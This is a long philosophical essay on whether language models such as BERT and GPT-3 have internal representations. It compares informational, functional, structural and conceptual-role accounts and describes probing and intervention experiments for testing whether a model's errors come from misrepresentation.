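Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* reconstructs Clark and Toribio's argument that some tasks are "representation-hungry" because they concern something absent or abstract. Tomorrow morning's coffee is absent, since it sends no signal to the person buying the beans. The pope's possessions are abstract in Clark and Toribio's sense, since a ring and a robe look nothing alike and no signal marks them both as his. The governor's task involves neither, because the flywheel is always there to turn the spindle.

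By this standard, both of Harding's examples look representation-hungry. The doctor's gender is absent, since nothing in the text reveals it. Nouns are an abstract category, since no shared spelling or position sets them apart from other words.

Clark and Toribio meant this as a challenge, not a proof. They allowed that such tasks might one day "succumb to some unexpected, representation-free, kind of explanation". Facchin, who rejects representational explanations of the mind, argues that the challenge also wrongly assumes that the information needed for such tasks is generally missing from the surroundings. His objection has some force for "waltzes", because the sentence BERT receives contains all the neighbouring words that show it to be a noun, but less for the doctor, because the prompt does not say whether the doctor is a man. Something left over from training must make up for that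 missing information, but it could still be a direct link between words.

### The error theory

An error theory is the view that all statements of a certain kind, such as those about witches turning milk sour, are meant to describe something but fail because it does not exist. If the error theory that Harding mentions is right, language models represent nothing, and her explanations of both errors are false.

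Facchin separates two claims that sceptics about representation in the mind often make together: that there are no representations, and that representations play no part in the best explanations. Someone could accept only the claim about explanations. For example, BERT might represent "waltzes" as a verb even if the word's rarity alone led to the rejection. Explaining BERT's error by that representation would then be wrong, even though the representation existed. The error theory makes the stronger claim that the model has no representations.

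Harding replies that even this dispute presupposes an account of representation. She is right that someone who denies that there are witches needs some idea of what a witch would be, but they don't need a full account. Suppose both sides agree that a state represents parts of speech only if it affects what the model does with words. If researchers then showed that no state tracking parts of speech affected BERT's outputs, the error theorist would be right about parts of speech, even if the two sides agreed on nothing else about representation.

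Other arguments for the error theory require more than a working criterion. An error theorist might grant that BERT has states that track parts of speech and affect its outputs, but deny that they stand for anything, arguing that only living things have states with content. A working criterion alone cannot settle this, because it is a claim about the nature of representation. Harding's reply therefore holds in every case if it requires only some shared criterion, but only in some cases if it requires a philosophical theory.

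### Winning by prediction

A rival explanation of a language model's errors might succeed without defining "represents", just as someone who could predict from bacteria which milk would turn sour had no need to define "witch". But predictive accuracy alone is a poor basis for comparing explanations, because the model's arithmetic already predicts its outputs perfectly and would beat every other explanation, including word statistics. It is more useful to compare explanations that are short enough for a person to apply and that predict which new sentences will cause errors.

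If researchers collected a thousand new sentences and found that rarity predicted BERT's mistakes well, while the presence of nouns that could be verbs added nothing to the prediction, they would have good reason to give up the explanation that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. They could do so without defining representation. BERT might still represent something else, such as how unusual a sentence is.

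If BERT instead made errors on nouns that could be verbs and handled rare sequences well, this would favour Harding's explanation over rarity, but it would not establish that BERT represents parts of speech. As Yetman argues, behaviour alone never settles whether a system has a representation. If Maha arrives home with the children, for example, she may have used a map, tried every road or kept turning right. Researchers would have to look inside BERT and know what sort of internal state would count as representing a verb.

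## What do the main accounts of representation say about the two examples?

Suppose researchers have looked inside both models and agree on what they found. In BERT, a pattern V in the activation vectors appears when a word serves as a verb. V also appeared for "waltzes" in John's sentence, and the later layers rejected the sentence because V came straight after the tensed verb "danced". In GPT-3, a pattern M appears for people whom the text calls "he" or "father". M also appeared for "the doctor", and it led the later layers to match "he" with the doctor.

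These findings are fictional, and real ones would be messier. But because the facts are fixed, any disagreement about whether V represents "verb" and M represents "male" must come from differences between the accounts of representation.

### Information

Informational accounts say that a state represents what it carries information about. On Dretske's strict definition, which Goldstein and Levinstein give in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a state carries the information that something is so if the probability of its being so is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. V cannot carry the information that "waltzes" is a verb in John's sentence, because it isn't a verb there. This definition, like the thin sense of "representation", therefore does not allow BERT's mistake to count as a misrepresentation.

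A looser measure is mutual information, which Yetman uses:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures how uncertain its value is, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. By this measure, V can carry information about verbs even if it sometimes appears with nouns.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a problem that the looser measure doesn't solve, known as the disjunction problem. Suppose horses cause a certain state in someone's brain, and some cows also cause it on dark nights. Because the state occurs with both, it seems to represent "horse or cow". But then someone who sees a cow and is in this state has made no mistake. Any apparent error can be counted as correct in the same way, by widening the category that the state is said to represent.

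V has the same problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hundred words include fifty verbs, five nouns that could be verbs elsewhere, and forty-five other words, and that V appears for forty-five of the verbs, all five of those nouns and nothing else. V then carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether a word is a verb, and about 0.76 bits about whether it is either a verb or a noun that could be one. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) If a state represents whatever it carries most information about, then V represents the wider category and was correct for "waltzes", and the error occurred in the later layers, which treated V as a sign of verbs alone.

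Dretske's answer was that content is fixed during learning. A state represents the information it carried at the end of the learning period, so if it later appears at the wrong time, it is in error. This suits a child who learns "horse" from clear examples better than it suits BERT, because developers usually stop training while the model is still making errors. If V still appeared for an occasional noun at that point, it never carried the information that a word is a verb. Fodor also objected that a cow on a dark night would have set off the child's state during the lessons, even if no cow actually appeared.

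Fodor's own answer is based on how the links between a state and its causes depend on each other. Zebras and cleverly painted mules both cause a person's ZEBRA state, but the mules do so only because zebras do. If zebras no longer caused the state, painted mules wouldn't either, but zebras would still cause it in someone who had learned to spot painted mules. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence, and on his account it is why ZEBRA means "zebra".

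It seems likely that the noun "waltzes" sets off V in BERT only because the verb "waltzes" does. If BERT had learned from texts in which "waltzes" was always a noun, the noun would presumably not have set off V, and better training could stop the noun from setting off V while verbs still did. On Fodor's account, then, V means "verb" and BERT misrepresented the word. These claims are about models nobody has trained, but someone could test them by training small ones.

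The doctor example is harder for both versions, because Harding made up the prompt and there is no doctor whose gender M could depend on. During training, M varied with wording, such as "he" and "father". Asymmetric dependence rules out "male or a doctor" as M's content, since "doctor" presumably sets off M only because so many texts about doctors contain masculine words. But it doesn't help us choose between "male" and "described in masculine words", because the two nearly always went together in the texts GPT-3 learned from.

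### Function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept the animal's ancestors alive. Teleosemantic accounts, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in different forms, explain content by functions of this kind. These accounts allow for misrepresentation, because a state can have the function of marking the presence of food and still appear when there is none, just as a heart can fail to pump.

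The two forms can assign different contents to the same state. Neander holds that a perceptual state represents the features it has the function of responding to. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection kept those states because they helped toads catch flies. For Neander, these states represent small, dark, moving objects. Others assign content according to what made the behaviour successful. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's case of a frog that snaps at little black flying things. The habit stabilised because these things were flies, or were nutritious, so the frog fails when it catches a flying speck that isn't food.

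Almost the same dispute arises over "waltzes". If V represents the features that trigger it, it represents something like "word with the usual marks of a verb". "Waltzes" has some of those marks, so V was correct, as it was when it stood for the wider category. But treating "waltzes" as a verb is useful only where it is one, so if V represents what made it useful, V represents "verb in this sentence" and misrepresented the word.

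BERT did not evolve, so any function it has must come from another source. Shea's account, varitel semantics, allows for this. Shea looks for internal states that bear some usable relation to the world, such as correlation or correspondence, and that interact in processes serving a task or function. He says that such accounts apply equally to deep neural networks. On this view, a system's function is to produce the outcomes that some process has stabilised. That process may be natural selection, the system's own survival, or learning from feedback. Goldstein and Levinstein also count training as a kind of selection. They think it makes no difference that mutations are random while changes to a network's parameters are not, because with both processes it makes sense to speak of a goal and of failing to reach it.

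A language model's function depends on how it is trained, as Williams argues in detail. Pretraining, the initial training to predict text, stabilises probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and the news spread slowly. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would name the wrong capital but correctly predict what people write.

Developers often train a model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of the model's answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model. If the raters reward honesty, training can discourage an answer because it is false. Williams concludes that such a model can have the function of giving true or otherwise appropriate answers.

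BERT's fine-tuning is a clear case by this standard, because it rewarded correct judgements of grammar, and information about which words are verbs helps with those. V was probably already there after pretraining, but the verdict is the same, because this information also helps to predict missing words.

The original GPT-3 had only pretraining. If the texts it learned from mostly called doctors "he", then M helped it predict those texts, and its training favoured treating the doctor as male. The resulting bias is therefore not a failure of function. If developers had then trained GPT-3 with raters who marked such answers down, the same behaviour would count as a failure.

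The prompt does not seem to give GPT-3 the function of answering who was unwell, though a user may well think that this is the task. A prompt changes none of the parameters, and so far nothing has stabilised the response to it. Millikan does allow functions to depend on circumstances. For example, a chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on, so on a brown branch it has the function of turning brown, even if no ancestor ever met that shade. Similarly, training a model to follow instructions could give it the function of following whatever instructions are in the prompt, but the original GPT-3 did not have this training either.

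In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, forms an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks and talks like Davidson, but he has no ancestors and has learned nothing. If content requires a history of selection, nothing in his head represents anything. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject teleosemantics, while Millikan accepts the result. Shea's version of teleosemantics has a milder consequence, because Swampman would begin to acquire functions as soon as he learned from feedback or his behaviour helped to keep him alive.

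In the language-model version, a random number generator happens to produce GPT-3's billions of parameters. The resulting twin would give the same answers about the doctor, by the same arithmetic. Yet on a historical account, "it represents the doctor as male" would be false of the twin even if it were true of GPT-3. This is awkward for anyone who uses that sentence to explain the answer, since both models contain whatever produced the answer.

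Defenders can reply that history still explains why GPT-3 contains a pattern that suits its task, whereas the twin has one by coincidence. The reply is fair, but Harding's researcher wanted to know why GPT-3 gave this answer, not how it came to have M.

### Structure

A map represents a city because the arrangement of marks on the paper mirrors the arrangement of the streets. Structural accounts, which Cummins came to favour in the 1990s, extend this idea to internal states. A structural correspondence matches each internal state x with a thing f(x) so that

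R(x₁, x₂) holds exactly when S(f(x₁), f(x₂)) holds,

where R is a relation among the states and S is a relation among the things. The relations can be quite different. R might be closeness between two activation vectors, and S likeness between two colours. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, accepts that two states may correspond to the same thing, as two symbols on a map may mark one town.

Correspondences like this are too common to establish representation by themselves. Williams gives the example of a frog whose brain states happen to have distances between them that match the distances between asteroids in a far-off galaxy. No one would say that the frog represents the asteroids. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Its processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, which rules out relations such as slight differences in colour between neurons,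 since these affect nothing in the brain. Its success must also depend on how well the internal relation matches the external one.

William Ramsey's related demand, which he calls the job description challenge, is that a state be called a representation only if it does a job recognisable as representing. The firing pin of a gun responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. Ramsey suspects that many so-called representations in the brain are like the firing pin. He accepts as representations states that work like maps or models, but in 2007 he concluded that connectionist theories, which explain cognition by neural networks, posit no such states.

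Those theories were about networks without attention, which may matter. Mallory points out that attention computes a number from each pair of vectors, so the relation between two vectors can affect what happens next. Earlier recurrent networks compressed everything into a single vector and had no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. Their vectors could stand in map-like relations, but the networks had no way to use those relations.

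V by itself looks like a firing pin, in that something sets it off and it causes a rejection. On a structural account, the explanation of BERT's error needs more, perhaps that the vectors for words in a sentence are arranged according to their grammatical relations and that the later layers use this arrangement. BERT's error would then be like that of a map that shows a village on the wrong side of a river. For Cummins, however, a representation's structure fixes what it represents, and error comes from applying it to something else, as when someone navigates Paris with a good map of Rome. On this view, BERT may have built an accurate structure for a sentence with two verbs and applied it to John's sentence.

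For the doctor, the starting point is a well-known correspondence between the step from one vector to another and a difference in gender. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting a simple language model's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Merullo and colleagues, whose work Williams describes, found that models use steps of this kind. They identified a vector that changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and adding it while the model was dealing with China changed the answer to "Beijing". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases, so the full mechanism must be more complicated.

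Williams warns that a model's vectors can match the world merely because they match patterns in text. The vectors for colour words partly mirror similarities between colours, but so do the patterns in which people use those words, and a model may be relying on the word patterns alone. He proposes an experiment to test which match the model relies on. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so researchers could shift the vectors towards the real capitals or towards the common word pairs, and see which shift improves the model's performance more. Performance has to be measured by how well the model predicts text if it has only been pretrained, and by whether its answers are true if it was trained on human feedback.

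Chen and colleagues did part of this by moving a model's activation vectors away from those that matched a city's real latitude and longitude. The model then became much worse at identifying the city's country. Williams objects that true answers were the wrong measure of success, because the models had only been pretrained, and that the researchers did not test the rival match, between the vectors and word patterns.

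An equivalent experiment on M would use jobs where the proportion of men differs from the proportion of masculine pronouns in texts about the job. If shifting the vectors towards the proportions of men helped GPT-3 more, a structural account would favour "male". If shifting them towards the pronoun proportions helped more, M would represent something about words.

### Role among other states

Conceptual-role accounts, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block defended, hold that an internal state's content comes from its role among other states, above all in reasoning. For example, to understand "and", a person must be ready to infer "it rained" from "it rained and it snowed". Knowing what "bachelor" means involves being ready to infer that a bachelor is unmarried. Harman included links with perception and action in a state's role. Block treated the internal role as one part of meaning and assigned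 reference to the world to another part.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this view to language models in 2022. They argued that models probably capture important aspects of meaning without referring to things in the world, and that whether a model does so depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which its training data and training objective don't settle. Shea's account implies almost the opposite. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, GPT-3 and its randomly generated twin have states with the same contents.

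On a conceptual-role account, V would mean "verb" if it played the full role of a verb. So far, its only effect is to cause difficulty when it follows another verb. To play the full role, it would also have to lead BERT to expect a subject and perhaps an object, and to accept "sings" in the same position but not "songs". If V did all this, then on this account BERT misrepresented "waltzes". The account seems especially well suited to grammatical categories, because being a verb is largely a matter of how a word combines with others.

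On conceptual-role accounts, M would need to lead to "husband", "father" and "Mr" as well as "he". But these accounts have difficulty accounting for mistakes. Suppose that GPT-3 moves from "doctor" to M every time. It may be prejudiced about doctors, or its state for "doctor" may mean "male doctor", in which case it is not prejudiced but uses the word oddly. Distinguishing these cases requires saying which steps are part of a state's meaning and which are further claims that could be false. There is no generally accepted way to do this.

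An experiment by Musker and Pavlick gives some evidence about roles. They told GPT-4 stories about objects such as a bundle of thick cloth on a four-foot stick, which one person had made to wipe up water and another later used for that. They varied the stories and asked how appropriate it was to call the object a mop. Changing what the object was like or how someone used it affected GPT-4's answers more than changing why it had been made, and the same is true of people's answers. GPT-4 seems to link the word to shape, use and purpose in roughly the way we do. Musker and Pavlick had only GPT-4's answers to go on, so they did not claim that it has a model of what makes something a mop.

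### Where the verdicts part

The table applies each account to the imagined findings about V and M.

| Account | Did V misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb? | Does M represent the doctor as male? |
|---|---|---|
| Information at the end of learning (Dretske) | Only if V had by then become a sure sign of verbs | Doubtful, since M went with wording |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Yes, if nouns set off V only because verbs do | Perhaps, but "described in masculine words" fits equally well |
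| Function of responding to features (Neander) | Probably not, since "waltzes" has some marks of a verb | Probably not, since M responds to masculine words |
| Function fixed by success (Millikan, Shea) | Yes, because fine-tuning rewarded correct judgements of grammar | Unclear after pretraining alone, more plausible after training on human feedback |
| Exploited structure (Cummins, Ramsey) | Only if V belongs to an arrangement that later layers use | Only if a match with actual gender, and not just with text, explains success |
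| Conceptual role (Harman, Block) | Yes, if V has the other effects of a verb state | Yes, if M has the other effects of "male", unless "doctor" just means "male doctor" |

In the "waltzes" example, nearly everyone could agree that V has something to do with verbs. They disagree about whether the error lies in V or in the layers after it, which affects how to repair the model. If V was wrong, the earlier layers need fixing, but if V only ever meant "could be a verb", the later layers need to check it against the rest of the sentence.

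In the doctor example, the accounts disagree about whether M is about men or only about words. Either content would explain why GPT-3 matched "he" with the doctor, but "GPT-3 represents the doctor as male" is true only if M is about men.

### Grammar and the world outside the text

Being a noun is a property of the words BERT receives as input, but being male is a property of people, and GPT-3 receives only text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a system that only computes with vectors could have states that are about things in the world, regardless of how people interpret those states.

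Stevan Harnad described an older form of the problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines each string of characters with more characters. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages so well that it can reply in place of one of them, although it has never seen the things they describe. A language model seems to be in the same position as the octopus.

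Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding": a state's links to things in the world, to sensory and motor states, to other words, to what speakers have agreed on, or to a store of facts. They argue that only links to things in the world, which they call referential grounding, can solve the vector grounding problem. Connecting the word "dog" to an image of a dog doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs. Links between words, which conceptual-role accounts rely on, also stay inside the system. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the notion that matters but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

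Coelho Mollo and Millière's own solution combines information with function. In a post on the published version of their paper, they set two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about something in the world, though the chain connecting them may be long and indirect. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. They think language models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world write the texts the models are trained on. Humans also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through books and instruments.

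For selection, they rely mainly on fine-tuning for accuracy, where success depends on facts about the world. More tentatively, they suggest that training to predict text may sometimes be enough. For example, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game does better if it keeps track of the board. On this view, a model doesn't need cameras or a robot body to represent the world. Nor would having them be enough, because a model that receives images might still represent only patterns of pixels.

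The long chain is the weaker part of the argument. Williams notes that people often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so the occurrence of a word such as "coconut" is a poor sign that the thing it names is nearby. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to a similar worry that representation doesn't require a direct causal link. A barometer's reading represents the coming storm, although neither causes the other and falling air pressure causes both. This reply helps the argument if texts about men are regularly connected to actual men, but it doesn't tell us whether M represents the texts or the men.

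Grammatical properties avoid this difficulty because what V is supposed to be about is in the text itself, and both of BERT's training stages rewarded sensitivity to it. Grammar is the easier case only in this respect. It remains open whether V means "verb" or "word that could be a verb", and adding a camera or fine-tuning on facts would not settle this.

The doctor case is also a little easier than it looks, because the prompt is about nobody in particular. GPT-3 doesn't need a state that refers to an actual doctor, any more than the reader of a novel does. Only "male" needs a link to the world. For GPT-3's successors, training that rewards accurate answers about real people could supply that link, since such answers often depend on getting someone's gender right. This training would favour a state that tracks who is male, and the model could apply that state to doctors in stories. The original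 GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so one would have to show that this was enough to supply the link.

A further doubt applies to both examples. In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple automatic controller because those states guide it to success. If that is enough for representation, a thermostat represents the temperature of the room. Dretske would accept this, as he does for the fuel gauge, but representation is then less of an achievement than the debate about language models suggests.

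Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the other doubt themselves. A model's training is so unlike human learning that its states may have contents for which people have no word. V might track a category that overlaps with "verb" but that grammarians have never used. The statement "BERT took 'waltzes' for a verb" would then be roughly right at best.

### Two verdicts on language models

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They collect conditions from the rival theories and argue that models meet each one. These conditions require a model's internal states to carry information, affect the output, take part in sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some kind of selection.

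Their main case is the Othello network that Yetman also cites. Small classifiers applied to its activation vectors identified whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. When researchers edited the vectors to change a square, the network's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. They argue that training for prediction selects for keeping track of the world, because doing so can be an efficient way to predict text. They are much less sure that models have beliefs and desires, partly because slight changes to a prompt can alter a model's behaviour so much.

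Meeting many conditions is better evidence of representation than meeting one, and it doesn't require choosing a theory. But the evidence is spread over several systems, including the Othello network, GPT-3 and Llama 2. Evidence that a state in one model carries information does not support the claim that a state in another mirrors structure. The Othello network comes closest to having evidence for every condition, but it represents only a board with sixty-four squares and fixed rules. Some results also point the other way, such as evidence that the network picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules.

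Yetman similarly concludes that representations drive some of what language models do. He argues by elimination, mainly by ruling out look-up tables. He also considers the writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that a language model is like a blurry compressed image of the web, and replies that compressing information into a form that helps with new cases is one way of forming representations. But his argument by elimination depends on covering the alternatives, and he doesn't consider direct links between words.

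His conditions do avoid counting everything as a representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the printer's ink, but it represents only the streets to someone who uses it to get around. Similarly, M might carry information about the decade in which a text appeared, but it would not represent the decade if GPT-3 made no use of that information.

Yetman's conditions don't determine whether M stands for "male" or "described in masculine words", and he says he is neutral about whether language models represent features of the world or only of text. Researchers could look for texts in which only one of these descriptions applies to a character. In *Twelfth Night*, for example, Viola disguises herself as a young man, and the other characters call her "he". If M appeared for Viola whenever they called her that, even after the text had made clear that she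 was a woman, it would be hard to maintain that M stands for being male.

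## How can an account of representation be turned into a test?

Nobody could spot a pattern like V just by looking at an activation vector, because nothing marks some of its numbers as being about verbs. A researcher who suspects that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb needs an experiment that could prove her wrong. Harding designs one around three criteria, and suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets all of them:

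- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the vector for a given input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A property here is a set of labels, such as "noun", "verb" and the other parts of speech. A task is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. For BERT, the inputs would be the sentences it has to judge, and a good output would give the correct judgement a high probability. Harding takes the criteria from conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse, and contributes an experiment for each one.

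### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activation vectors. To build one for parts of speech, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through BERT, keeps the vector for each word at some layer, and pairs it with the label a human annotator gave the word. She trains the probe on these pairs and leaves BERT unchanged. For each vector, the probe then produces a probability for every label.

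The probe's score is its cross-entropy loss. When a word has one correct label, the loss is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave that label, so the loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. Harding counts a probe as successful if its average loss stays below some threshold on sentences it was not trained on. A probe that had only memorised its training pairs would do badly on these sentences.

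The loss also sets a minimum on the mutual information between the labels Z and the vectors h, which is

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h).

H(Z) can be estimated from how common each label is. H(Z|h), the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the vector, is harder, because it depends on the true probability of each label given each vector, which nobody knows. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, get round this by splitting the probe's expected loss into two parts:

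loss = H(Z|h) + the probe's average error.

The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. This measures how far apart they are, and it is never negative. The loss therefore can't be smaller than H(Z|h), which gives

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss.

Suppose there are two equally common labels, so H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe's loss is 0.2 bits. The vectors then carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the label. A worse probe with a loss of 0.9 bits would show only that they carry at least 0.1 bits. Its poor result wouldn't mean that the rest of the information was missing, since a better probe might find it.

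### Information that is bound to be there

Pimentel and colleagues use the same mathematics to argue that finding this information proves little. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they can't carry more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. They don't carry less either, provided that BERT never computes the same vector for two different sentences or for two positions in a sentence. Somebody could then, in principle, work backwards from the vectors to the sentence. Processing can lose information but never add any, so if S is the sentence,

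I(Z;S) ≥ I(Z;BERT(S)) ≥ I(Z;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Z;S).

The first and last quantities are the same, so all of them are equal. A good enough probe will therefore succeed for any property that the sentence determines. Nothing in the proof depends on BERT's training, so a probe would also succeed on a network with random parameters, as long as the network gave different sentences different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, not about BERT's vectors.

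Networks can differ in how easy the information is to extract. An encrypted letter contains everything that was in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Pimentel and colleagues want researchers to study this "ease of extraction", but point out that it is hard to define. Counting a probe's layers doesn't measure it, because a network with a single hidden layer can compute almost any function if that layer is large enough.

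Pimentel and colleagues also disagree with an earlier proposal by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who worried that a powerful probe might learn the task on its own instead of finding the answer in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and preferred probes that did well on real parts of speech but badly on the random labels, which can only be memorised. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, because it gives the tightest bound.

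Harding's framework suggests that each side is right about a different use of probes. A researcher who wants to know how much information the vectors carry should use the strongest probe she can train. But if the probe is meant to stand in for BERT's later layers, it should extract information only in ways those layers plausibly could. Since the later layers presumably don't work by memorising words, Hewitt and Liang's method is a reasonable way to choose such probes.

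Pimentel's theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe will find the doctor's gender in GPT-3's vectors, because the prompt doesn't specify it. The researcher would have to train her probe on texts in which it is clear whether a person is a man or a woman, and then apply it to the vector for "doctor". If the probe gave "male" a high probability, she would learn something about GPT-3 that she couldn't have worked out from the prompt alone. She would still need to find out whether the later layers use this information.

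### Four ways to change a vector

Information is not a substance, as Yetman points out, so it can't literally have effects; only its vehicle, here a vector, can. To say that BERT uses information about parts of speech must mean that its output depends on the vector in a way that fits this content.

Harding spells this out as a claim about an intervention. If someone reduced the information that h(s) carries about a property but otherwise left the vector unchanged, the output would get worse. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces experiments of this kind to a philosophical approach to causation, on which one finds out what a factor contributes by changing it and holding all others fixed.

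Mutual information measures how vectors and labels vary together across many inputs, so strictly speaking a single vector carries none. Harding therefore defines the information in a single vector relative to a probe, which predicts labels from vectors, and measures it by how certain the probe is. If the probe gives "verb" a probability of 0.99 for one vector and 0.5 for another, the first vector carries more information, whether or not the word is a verb.

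This raises the question of which code BERT's later layers use. Researchers know all the arithmetic in those layers, but not which parts of it amount to reading a part of speech. Harding therefore requires the same result from every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers. As rough constraints, she suggests that these probes should be linear and no larger than their success requires. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the vector's numbers before turning the results into probabilities. There is some evidence that networks store many properties in a form that linear probes can read, even though the networks themselves aren't linear. Harding treats both constraints as open to revision, and says that which probes belong in the set is an open problem.

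In the table, the intervention a replaces h with a(h), and g is any successful and plausible probe for the property Z. The divergence D(p‖q) is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all labels.

| Condition | What the intervention must do | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | Make every such probe for Z less certain | H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) |
| Control | Leave the probabilities from probes for another property Y almost unchanged | D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0 |
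| Modify | Bring every such probe for Z closer to chosen probabilities q | D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h)) |
| Correct | Bring every such probe for Z closer to the true probabilities p | D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h)) |

A full *ablate*, *modify* or *correct* intervention must also meet the control condition for every property other than Z. Harding says that the system uses its information about Z on an input if and only if an *ablate* intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way", and that a vector misrepresents Z if and only if a *correct* intervention makes the output better in an expected way.

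An example from Harding shows why the control condition matters. BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and it correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher suspects that it does so because it represents "man" as singular and "children" as plural. She removes the information about number from the vector, and BERT's preference disappears, as she predicted. But without noticing, she has also scrambled the information about which words depend on which, so the preference may have disappeared because BERT can no longer identify "man" as the subject of the verb. Probes for sentence structure would have revealed the damage.

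### "Waltzes" in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a researcher has a successful probe for parts of speech, restricted for simplicity to "noun" and "verb", and applies it to BERT's vector for "waltzes" at a middle layer. The probe gives "verb" 0.8 and "noun" 0.2. Its entropy is

−(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits.

An ablate intervention might move the probe's output to 0.5 for each label, which raises the entropy to 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. It isn't obvious what BERT should then do with John's sentence, because the removed information was wrong and losing it might even improve BERT's answer. Harding advises testing Use on inputs the model already handles well. For example, BERT might correctly reject "John danced sings across the room" with a probability of 0.9. If it relies on parts of speech, making its vector for "sings" neutral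 between noun and verb should lower that probability, perhaps to 0.6.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher returns to the sentence that BERT got wrong. "Waltzes" is a noun, so the true probabilities are 1 for "noun" and 0 for "verb", and the divergence equals −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to "noun". Before the intervention that probability is 0.2, so the divergence is about 2.32 bits. A correct intervention that raises it to 0.9 reduces the divergence to about 0.15 bits.

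The researcher then runs the later layers on the altered vector. If the probability BERT gives that the sentence is grammatical rises from, say, 0.3 to 0.7, the explanation that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb has passed this test. If the probability stays at 0.3, the explanation is wrong, at least for this vector. Harding would have the researcher repeat the test for other parts of the model. The choice of layer matters because BERT's classifier reads only the last layer's vector for the first token, so changing that layer's vector for "waltzes" could not affect the result, whatever the vector represented.

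A rise to 0.7 would not be conclusive. When the researcher pushed the vector towards "noun", she may also have made "waltzes" more expected, and BERT may have scored the sentence low only because it was unusual. She can check this with a probe for how expected each word is. If that probe's output hardly changed, rarity is unlikely to explain the rise. If it changed a lot, the control condition has failed and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

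### What would correct the doctor's gender?

For the GPT-3 prompt, the same procedure oddly makes the correct condition and the ablate condition coincide, because the prompt leaves the doctor's gender open. Harding's definitions allow true probabilities other than 1 and 0, and the natural choice here is 0.5 for "male" and 0.5 for "female". With two labels, moving a probe closer to equal probabilities is the same as making it less certain.

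This is consistent because the researcher can test Use on other prompts, where the text says that someone is a man and GPT-3 needs that information to work out who "he" is. Removing the information should make the answers worse on those prompts, while the same kind of change should make them better on the doctor prompt.

"Better" is harder to define for the doctor than for "waltzes", since "the doctor" and "the patient" are both acceptable answers. If GPT-3 is scored on giving the same answer whichever pronoun appears, making the vector neutral would presumably raise its score, so the vector misrepresented the doctor. If it is scored on predicting how people continue such texts, and most writers treat doctors as men, making the vector neutral would lower its score, so there was no misrepresentation. Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task, so two researchers who chose different tasks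 could agree on every measurement and still reach opposite verdicts.

### Changes "in an expected way"

The first version of Harding's test counted any worsening of the output as evidence that the model used the information, and any improvement as evidence of misrepresentation. She later added the requirement that the output change "in an expected way", which she credits to an anonymous referee for the journal. The referee imagined a model that has to choose the verb after "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about number moves these to 50% each, the model was using the information. But if the model switches to "was" with 99% and "were" with 1%, its output still reflects that the subject is singular. The output may be worse, but the intervention has evidently disturbed something to do with tense.

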